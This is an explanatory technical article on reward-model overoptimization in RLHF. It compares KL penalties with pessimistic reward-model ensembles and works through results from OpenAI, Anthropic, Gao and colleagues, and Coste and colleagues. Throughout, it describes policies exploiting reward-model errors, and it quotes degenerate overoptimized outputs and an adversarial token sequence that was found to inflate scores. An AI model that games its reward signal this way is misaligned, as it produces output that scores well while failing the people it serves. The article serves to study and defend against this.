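# Why language-model developers have used KL penalties rather than pessimistic reward-model ensembles

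## Reward models, overoptimization and the two defences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, developers collect human judgments, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and train the language model (the policy) to score well on those predictions. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that the reward model gives high scores to but people find poor.

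Researchers proposed two defences against overoptimization early on. The KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. A pessimistic reward-model ensemble scores each response with several reward models and lowers the combined score when the individual scores differ.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already learned to continue text and then to imitate human-written answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the sequence that later work followed. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the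 developers trained the reward model on these pairs.

To turn pairs into scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden strength r(x,y), and it makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two strengths:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

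loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other response's. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in score matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. This is harmless with one reward model but causes problems for ensembles.

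The last stage optimizes the policy against the scores in one of several ways. The simplest is best-of-n, which requires no further training. The policy writes n responses, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy further. It samples a response and makes it more likely if its score is higher than a separate value network predicted, or less likely if the score is lower. PPO also uses clipping to limit how much each update can change the policy.

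Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (*Follow the Winners*, 2026). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), this saves roughly half the memory and compute.

### Overoptimization and how to measure it

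Optimizing a policy more strongly against a reward model keeps raising its score, so a decline in quality shows only when people read the output. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked labelers to compare summaries from policies optimized to different degrees. Labelers preferred the summaries after light optimization. With more optimization, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

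The paper includes samples from a policy that was overoptimized against the reward model. For one post, a human wrote that a 28-year-old man in San Jose wanted to learn gymnastics, while the policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a run of question marks and abuse. Its summaries of quite different posts contained the same misspellings and ended with the same plea for help.

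Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where a higher reward-model score still means a better response. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what the labelers wanted. Researchers usually describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

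Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take many human labels, at many points in training and for many reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a cheaper method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later experiments have copied it. They replaced the human with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

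The horizontal axis of such a plot is usually the KL distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from its starting model. This is the log of the policy's probability for a response minus the log of the starting model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. For best-of-n, the standard estimate is log n − (n−1)/n, which requires no sampling.

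Gao and colleagues found that with best-of-n the gold score follows the curve d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this form using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, d·(a − b·log d), but covers far more KL distance for the same gain, so KL distance is a poor measure for comparing one method with another.

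The method is limited because the gold reward model is also learned and makes mistakes. When a proxy shares one of those mistakes, the experiment will record an improvement that a human reader would not see.

### The KL penalty

The first defence uses the same KL distance as a charge. The frozen copy from which the policy drifts is the reference policy, π_ref, and training maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

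where π is the policy and β is a coefficient that the developer chooses. In practice the developer runs each sampled response through both models, subtracts the log-probabilities and takes β times the difference off the reward. Ouyang and colleagues applied this charge at every token, with the stated aim of mitigating overoptimization. GRPO in its original form puts the same quantity in the loss as a separate term. Neither version is the same thing as PPO's clip, which limits the size of a single step and says nothing about how far many steps may add up.

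Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. The first reason would hold even for a flawless reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without a penalty the ideal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if others score nearly as well.

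With the penalty, the ideal policy has an exact form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

If Z(x) is the sum of the right-hand side over all responses, then for any one prompt the objective above equals β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from this tilted distribution. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the tilted distribution, so the objective is maximized there. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

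β sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure from the reference. If two responses' scores differ by one point, the optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies the reference's odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e, about 2.7. At β = 10 the factor is 1.1, so the policy barely moves. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and the reference hardly matters. A response to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its finite score. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows the direction of training.

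That formula leaves the reward model unchanged, including its errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats KL control as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty score without correcting the score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, add that developers often want the policy to move away from the reference where they can be confident that the move is an improvement. The penalty applies at the same rate to these moves as to harmful ones.

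### The pessimistic ensemble

The second defence works on the score. A developer trains k reward models, for instance on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and combines their scores R₁ to R_k for each response. The hope is that the members make different mistakes, so that disagreement marks the places where the scores are unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

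- Mean: R_mean = (1/k)·Σ R_i
- Worst-case optimization (WCO): R_WCO = min R_i
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R_UWO = R_mean − λ·(1/k)·Σ (R_i − R_mean)²

Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores is not pessimistic, because one member that wildly overrates a response still raises the average, and the policy can exploit that. Worst-case optimization (WCO) takes the lowest score, which protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. It has no setting to tune, but it can sometimes be too cautious. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts the variance across members from the mean, and the coefficient λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward.

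Taking the minimum score across an ensemble requires the members' scores to have a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not provide. Each model's scores for all responses to a given prompt can shift by a constant without changing the loss, so the lowest score may reflect only that offset. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

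*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can shift belief toward the ensemble members with low scores but is penalized for each shift. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the pessimistic reward is −τ·log of the average of exp(−R_i/τ). This approaches the mean as τ goes to infinity and WCO as τ goes to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it reduces to UWO with λ = 1/(2τ). The paper sets τ equal to β for convenience, but states explicitly that β governs drift from the reference model while τ governs how doubt about the reward is treated.

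### Three answers to one prompt

To illustrate the separation, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, each scored by five reward models. A is a sound answer. B is a poor one that happens to trigger an error in the first reward model. C is also bad, but in a way that all five models reward.

| Answer | Reference probability | Five scores | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
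| A | 0.70 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.29 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| C | 0.01 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the first reward model alone and a KL penalty at β = 1, the weights from the formula are 0.70·e¹ ≈ 1.9 for A, 0.29·e⁶ ≈ 117 for B and 0.01·e³ ≈ 0.2 for C, so the ideal policy puts about 98% of its probability on B. The penalty is working as designed. Moving entirely to B incurs a penalty of only 1.24 nats, because the reference already gave that answer nearly a third of the time, and B's faulty score is six points. Moving entirely to C would incur a penalty of 4.6 nats, which outweighs its score of three points. A developer could raise β until A overtakes B, but that takes a β of about 5.7, at which a genuine one-point improvement would shift the odds by less than a fifth.

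With WCO and no KL penalty, B's score falls to 0 because four of the five ensemble members do not rate it highly. C keeps its score of 3 because all five members give it that score, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on C. Using the mean or UWO gives the same policy.

WCO together with the penalty at β = 1 gives weights of 1.9, 0.29 and 0.2, or about 80% on A, 12% on B and 8% on C. Replacing WCO with the mean lowers A to 62% and raises B to 31%. UWO raises A to 88%, but it does so by scoring B lower than any member did. Hahami and colleagues warn of this overshoot; their full formula with τ = 1 would give B a score of 0.22.

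The KL penalty penalizes answers that are rare under the reference model, and the ensemble those on which the reward models disagree, so neither can replace the other. Combining them works here because C is rare and the reward models disagree about B. If B and C swapped reference probabilities, C would be common as well as overrated by all five models, and WCO with the KL penalty would put about 75% probability on it.

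Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example of each kind of bad answer from a dialogue model. One is an off-topic reply that a single reward model scored highly but the ensemble scored lower. The other is a long-winded reply that answered nothing, yet every member of the ensemble scored it highly.

If the two defences do different jobs, was it evidence or convenience that led developers to make the KL penalty a standard part of RLHF and leave the pessimistic ensemble mostly to research papers? The contrast holds for recipes published from about 2019 to 2024. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that by 2026 several leading open-weight recipes, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, had no KL penalty either.

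## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022: what the KL penalty did in early RLHF

OpenAI borrowed the KL penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

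Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for the same two reasons as Stiennon and colleagues did a year later, to keep outputs varied and scores valid. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### A target distance and a moving coefficient

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made their results hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and let β move. At each step t, their controller takes the gap between the current KL distance and the target, as a fraction of the target, and clips it:

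e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_(t+1) = β_t·(1 + 0.1·e_t)

If the policy's KL divergence is 50% above the target, the error reaches its maximum of 0.2 and the penalty coefficient β rises by 2%. A hundred such corrections in a row multiply β by about seven. The target was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones. For summarization, the researchers went back to a fixed β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

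The controller keeps the policy near a set KL distance, but developers still have to choose that distance, and a rising β can itself spoil a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller in which the reward began to drop midway, because the policy had drifted so far that the KL term dominated. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much greater KL distance. The reward came from the same reward model that the policies were trained to maximize, so the comparison does not show which policy wrote better text.

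Other developers also treated a large KL distance as a warning sign. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training with adaptive control and then discarding every run that ended with a KL distance above 20, because larger distances had tended to come with repetitive reward hacking.

### InstructGPT: a fixed coefficient of 0.02

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.02. They trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it less suitable for initializing PPO's value network. Using a reward model and value network of that size would also have greatly increased PPO's compute requirements. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter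 reward models led to equally strong policies.

The best evidence that the penalty helped comes from an appendix to the same paper. Ouyang and colleagues varied β and asked labelers to rate the resulting policies. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2 and peaked at around 0.01 to 0.02. Using human ratings avoids the weakness of experiments that judge policies with a second reward model. The results do not show why the unpenalized policy did badly, or whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better.

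The KL penalty did not fully preserve the model's existing abilities, although people often credit it with doing so. After PPO training, InstructGPT's scores fell on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising the penalty coefficient β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates worked much better. With a large enough weight on that text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered its SQuAD and DROP scores with little loss of reward. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with the pretraining term, which had a weight of 27.8.

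### Anthropic's assistant: a coefficient of 0.001

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's version of the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies and reward models (which they called preference models) with up to 52 billion parameters. They used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and wrote that the KL penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

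The arithmetic supports Anthropic's claim that the penalty probably had little effect. Its policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty reduced the average reward by at most 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time.

| | Largest policy | Reward model | KL coefficient | New comparisons from the trained policy |
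|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million | 774 million | Adaptive, or fixed at 0.03 or 0.1 | Throughout training in the online runs |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 175 billion | 6 billion | 0.02 | Some, though most came from supervised models |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 52 billion | Up to 52 billion | 0.001 | Roughly weekly |

The coefficients are only loosely comparable, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of 1, while the two later teams used scores in the log-odds units of the Bradley–Terry model.

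Bai and colleagues tested how far a policy could exploit its reward model by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training separate preference models on each. They optimized policies against a model from the first half and scored them with models from the second. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave the higher score. Larger preference models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

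A pessimistic ensemble would lower the reward in response to this kind of disagreement. Anthropic's researchers only measured the disagreement, and they warned that this could miss problems, because two preference models that share a weakness will both give a high score to a response that exploits it.

Bai and colleagues also saw overoptimization in their models' output. Many of their earlier policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users who expressed the slightest unhappiness to seek therapy. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Their account of the fix does not mention a stronger KL penalty.

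### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in their experiments with a gold reward model. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. They trained with several penalty coefficients and plotted the gold score against the KL distance each policy reached.

The runs all followed the same curve of gold score against distance, and a larger coefficient made a policy settle at an earlier point on it. Gao and colleagues compared this effect to early stopping, because a developer could get the same gold score by training without the penalty and stopping at the right moment. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

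With α and β_fit in place of a and b, their curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d·(α − β_fit·log d), with d = √KL

The second constant, β_fit, describes how quickly overoptimization reduces the gains. Gao and colleagues obtained it by fitting the curve to gold scores after training. They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. As the proxy reward model grew, β_fit fell smoothly while α hardly changed, so a larger reward model gives a higher peak at a greater KL distance. The size of the policy mattered much less. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance.

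With illustrative values of α = 1 and β_fit = 0.4, the slope of the curve, α − β_fit − β_fit·log d, is zero when log d = α/β_fit − 1 = 1.5. The gold score therefore peaks at about 1.8, when d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats. By 100 nats it has fallen to 0.8, and at about 148 nats it is back to zero, no better than the untrained policy. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping at 10 or 40 nats still gives a score within 8% of the peak. A developer who checks quality now and then therefore does not need to stop exactly at the peak.

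Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings for the early-stopping result, and they had seen some evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without a KL penalty were still restrained, because PPO limits each update and so indirectly slows the drift from the starting model. They did not know why this implicit limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. Coste and colleagues later ran their own comparison of the penalty with ensembles.

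In more recent experiments, training with the KL penalty has clearly worked better than training without it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with an ordinary reward model produced a much better policy with the penalty than without it. Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic made the penalty unnecessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares methods after tuning the strength of each. Unregularized training mostly brought modest gains over the supervised model, and the KL penalty did reasonably well. Penalizing large gradients gave the best results overall.

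These findings are consistent with the early-stopping account. An unpenalized run that continues past its peak will end with a worse policy than a penalized run that settles near that peak, even if both follow the same curve. To show that the penalty does more than stop training early, an experiment has to compare policies at the same KL distance or use the unpenalized run's best checkpoint.

### Fresh comparisons

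If the penalty only picks a point on the curve, a developer who wants a higher peak has to change the curve, for example by collecting new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them.

In online runs in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were already training the reward model before PPO began and retraining it 19 more times during PPO. For summarization, labelers preferred the resulting policy by roughly two to one over a policy whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs. Retraining made no difference on the style tasks. The online runs were hard to engineer because a bug in data collection, reward modeling or PPO broke the whole process. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, repeating a cycle of collecting data, training a reward model, and training the policy with that reward model frozen.

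Anthropic's procedure followed that pattern on a roughly weekly cycle. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new preference models and policies from the mixture. They reasoned that preference models become unreliable at high scores because they have seen few very good responses, which an optimized policy supplies. RLHF also makes a policy's outputs less varied, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

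Anthropic tested whether fresher data helped by comparing two training runs on datasets of equal size. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other used about 15,000 each from that collection, best-of-n sampling and earlier rounds of RLHF. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. Since the datasets were the same size, the improvement did not come from having more data, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the RLHF rounds from that of the best-of-n samples.

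Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. Suppose the total distance d consists of k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round covers a distance d/k and adds (d/k)·(α − β_fit·log(d/k)) to the gold score. Adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d·(α − β_fit·log d + β_fit·log k)

Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the gold score by β_fit·d·log k over a single round. In the example above, splitting the distance of 4.5 into four rounds raises the score from 1.8 to about 4.3. If each round instead continues to its own peak, the total score is about 7.2 (four times 1.8), at a KL distance of about 320 nats.

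These figures are surely too optimistic. The derivation assumes that α and β_fit stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. The fitted curve also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which Gao and colleagues consider unrealistic, and short rounds stay near that point. They expected the formula to fail once k grew large enough. In their analysis, retraining on fresh data also does not remove the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise in the reward, which enters the formula through α.

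Retraining also reproduces the labelers' mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, in 98% of cases for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. More comparisons from the same labelers would have reinforced the copying.

### Errors with a heavy tail

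Gao and colleagues' result is empirical, and another reward model might behave worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what a KL penalty can guarantee in principle. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. The guarantee depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. The error is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

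When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference policy, yet be no better than the reference in true quality. Such a policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an enormous error.

Suppose the reference policy produces an error above x with probability 1/x³, so an error above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL distance of only about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, with a KL distance of about 0.0003 nats. If the tail is instead exponential, so that the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), both policies are about 10 nats from the reference and can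 no longer make these gains with a small KL distance.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit.

To find out which case applies, they sampled scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They then searched for token sequences that it would score too highly. The best sequence scored 2.24 against a baseline of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model, and would raise the average reward by about 0.02. A more powerful search might still find a worse sequence.

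The theorem for light-tailed, independent errors predicts no overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked. They also single out controllers like Ziegler's as risky under heavy-tailed error, because once the KL distance is fixed, a policy can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary responses get worse.

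The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference, but whether training finds one depends on the optimizer. Capping the reward rules out these policies, and a different penalty can too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergences, which penalize large increases in a rare response's probability much more heavily. One member of this family corresponds to the chi-squared divergence. In the example above, the two exploits have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so the more extreme one receives a larger penalty instead of a smaller one. The paper proves that for a broad class of tails, including some heavier than exponential, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds reward inflation.

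### How much a small coefficient can do

A rough calculation suggests that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 or 0.001 did little to limit the average drift. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to √KL. If d is √KL and the reward rises by one point per unit of d, training with a penalty maximizes d − β·d², which peaks at d = 1/(2β). Holding the policy at 20 nats, the peak in the earlier example, takes a β of about 0.11. At β = 0.02 the balance point is 625 nats, and at 0.001 it is 250,000. The reward would stop rising in proportion to √KL long before that, but Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats, so something else must have kept them there, most likely the length of the runs, the learning rate and PPO's limit on each update.

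This seems at odds with the InstructGPT labelers' ratings, which were clearly worse when β was zero. One possible explanation is that the average distance doesn't show how the penalty affects individual responses. If a policy always wrote the adversarial sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, the penalty would be about 1,340 nats times β, which is 27 points at β = 0.02 and 1.3 points at β = 0.001. The sequence gains only 1.9 points of reward, so writing it would greatly lower the policy's total score at the larger coefficient and slightly raise it at the smaller one. These numbers come from different models with different reward scales, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

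A fluent exploit incurs a much smaller penalty. If the reference policy already recommends therapy in 5% of its answers to a sensitive question, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of about 3 nats from it. The penalty is then 0.06 points at β = 0.02 and 0.003 at β = 0.001. This suggests that a small penalty guards well against gibberish but only weakly against plausible answers that the reward model overrates. Both companies relied more on people to guard against such answers. Anthropic used its weekly comparisons, and OpenAI used labelers' ratings when it chose its settings.

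OpenAI also trained several reward models that it could have combined into an ensemble. To check whether its reward models generalized to new labelers, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on four of the groups, with three random seeds. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. Ouyang and colleagues took this as evidence that one reward model would generalize well enough, and trained every InstructGPT policy against a single reward model.

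## The Cambridge experiment: five reward models against one

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported lowering the reward where their reward models disagreed. Coste and colleagues, three researchers at Cambridge and one at University College London, tried this in 2023. They knew of no earlier study that used ensembles to counter overoptimization in language models, and their results are still the strongest early case for doing so.

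### One dataset, five seeds

The experiment used Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large gold reward model stands in for human labelers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, and the proxy reward models came from the same family and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

After supervised fine-tuning, the policy generated two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. Human labelers disagree on a quarter or more of such pairs, so the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset. The resulting reward models correctly predicted 60% to 75% of held-out comparisons.

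Coste and colleagues trained the five members of each ensemble on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Giving each member its own portion of the data would have made them more diverse, but the researchers decided against it because reward models trained on less data are less accurate.

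They optimized against these scores with best-of-n, for n up to 12,500, and with PPO for 3,000 steps. Best-of-n at that scale is practical only for research. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time and moved the policy only 8.4 nats from its starting point. Most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, but some went further.

According to an appendix, the ensemble member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trained five reward models and kept only the most accurate one could therefore have picked a model that was easier to exploit, which helps explain why someone would want to use all five.

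### Best-of-n: most of the gain came from averaging

With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. (The paper's abstract gives the upper figure as 70%.) WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in the range tested, but taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

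A percentage gain in a reward-model score is hard to interpret, because it depends on where the score's zero lies. Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold model preferred an ensemble policy's response to one from a policy trained or selected with a single reward model. These are the figures with noisy labels:

| Size of each reward model | Optimizer | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
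| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

A 75% higher gold score thus corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons. Under best-of-n, the mean achieved most of that advantage without pessimism. With the 1.3-billion-parameter models, UWO won 73.8% of comparisons and the mean won 72.3%, where equally good policies would be expected to win 50%. The average of several noisy estimates of the same quantity is better than any one of them, and averaging removes noise such as random label errors.

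PPO gave a different result. The mean of five 7-million-parameter models hardly beat a single one, while UWO won 59% of comparisons. PPO can keep changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score, so it has more chance to exploit one member's errors. This is visible in the variance of scores across members, which grew to between 2.5 and 3 times its starting value when PPO trained on the mean, but grew by about 20% with UWO and noisy labels.

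### PPO: the best result used both defences

Under PPO with no KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization and ended with higher gold scores than the other methods, but their scores still fell late in training. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented this decline with no notable loss of performance. A policy trained on a single reward model with noisy labels needed β = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which kept its gold score well below the ensembles' scores.

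At a distance of 100 nats, β = 0.01 subtracts one point from the average reward, while β = 0.2 subtracts 20. The ensemble let the policy move much further from the reference model before its quality suffered, but the KL penalty was still necessary.

However, a developer with one reward model would not have chosen β = 0.2. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues picked the coefficient that gave each method its best final gold score. For the single reward model this was also 0.01, although the policy overoptimized at that setting. With noisy labels, a penalty large enough to stop overoptimization completely led to a lower final gold score.

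The closest comparison is therefore between policies trained with β = 0.01 against either one 44-million-parameter reward model or five. UWO won 60% of these comparisons with clean labels and 63% with noisy ones. This is a real improvement over the KL penalty alone, though smaller than the headline percentages suggest. Part of it may be due to timing, because the win rates compare policies after the last PPO step. A developer who stopped the single-model run near its peak would have lost less by using only one reward model.

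Coste and colleagues found that the ensembles kept their advantage with more or less training data and when 35% of the labels were wrong. Gains levelled off at four or five members, and four did noticeably better than three. UWO worked with most reasonable values of λ, so it needed little tuning. In a run of 10,000 steps with β = 0.01 and noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level. The researchers concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, which would matter to a developer who can't check quality often, but they showed this only for 44-million-parameter reward models.

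The paper also prints sample responses. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the single-model PPO policy names the right one, then repeats for a long paragraph that it is a major hub. The WCO and UWO policies write more varied answers, which put the airport 43 miles from the city and 70 miles to its east. It is actually less than 15 miles south of the city. Pessimism removed much of the repetition but could not add knowledge that the policy and its reward models both lacked.

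### What a fixed reward model leaves untested

The policy was less than a hundredth the size of the largest InstructGPT model. No person judged its output in the main results, so outputs that the gold model wrongly scored highly could have counted as improvements.

The artificial label noise also favoured ensembles. Flipped labels have no pattern that a reward model can generalize to new responses, so members with different seeds are likely to fit them differently. Real labelers make systematic mistakes, such as the preference for copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues found in summarization. All five members would learn such a preference from the same comparisons, so they would not disagree about it.

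Coste and colleagues trained their reward models once and froze them, while Anthropic retrained its own roughly every week. For developers, this is probably the experiment's most important limitation. Coste and colleagues ask whether ensembles would bring similar gains if the reward models were retrained regularly, but they leave the question open.

The gains may be smaller when reward models are retrained on fresh comparisons, because these correct errors on the kinds of responses the policy now writes, which are also the ones whose reward an ensemble would have lowered. An ensemble may even make retraining less effective. Responses on which its members disagree are often the most useful ones to label, and a policy trained to avoid disagreement produces fewer of them. However, a policy can exploit frozen reward models within a week of PPO, and an ensemble could limit the damage until the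 next update. An experiment would have to compare one retrained reward model with a retrained ensemble at the same labeling budget.

### Where the variance penalty comes from

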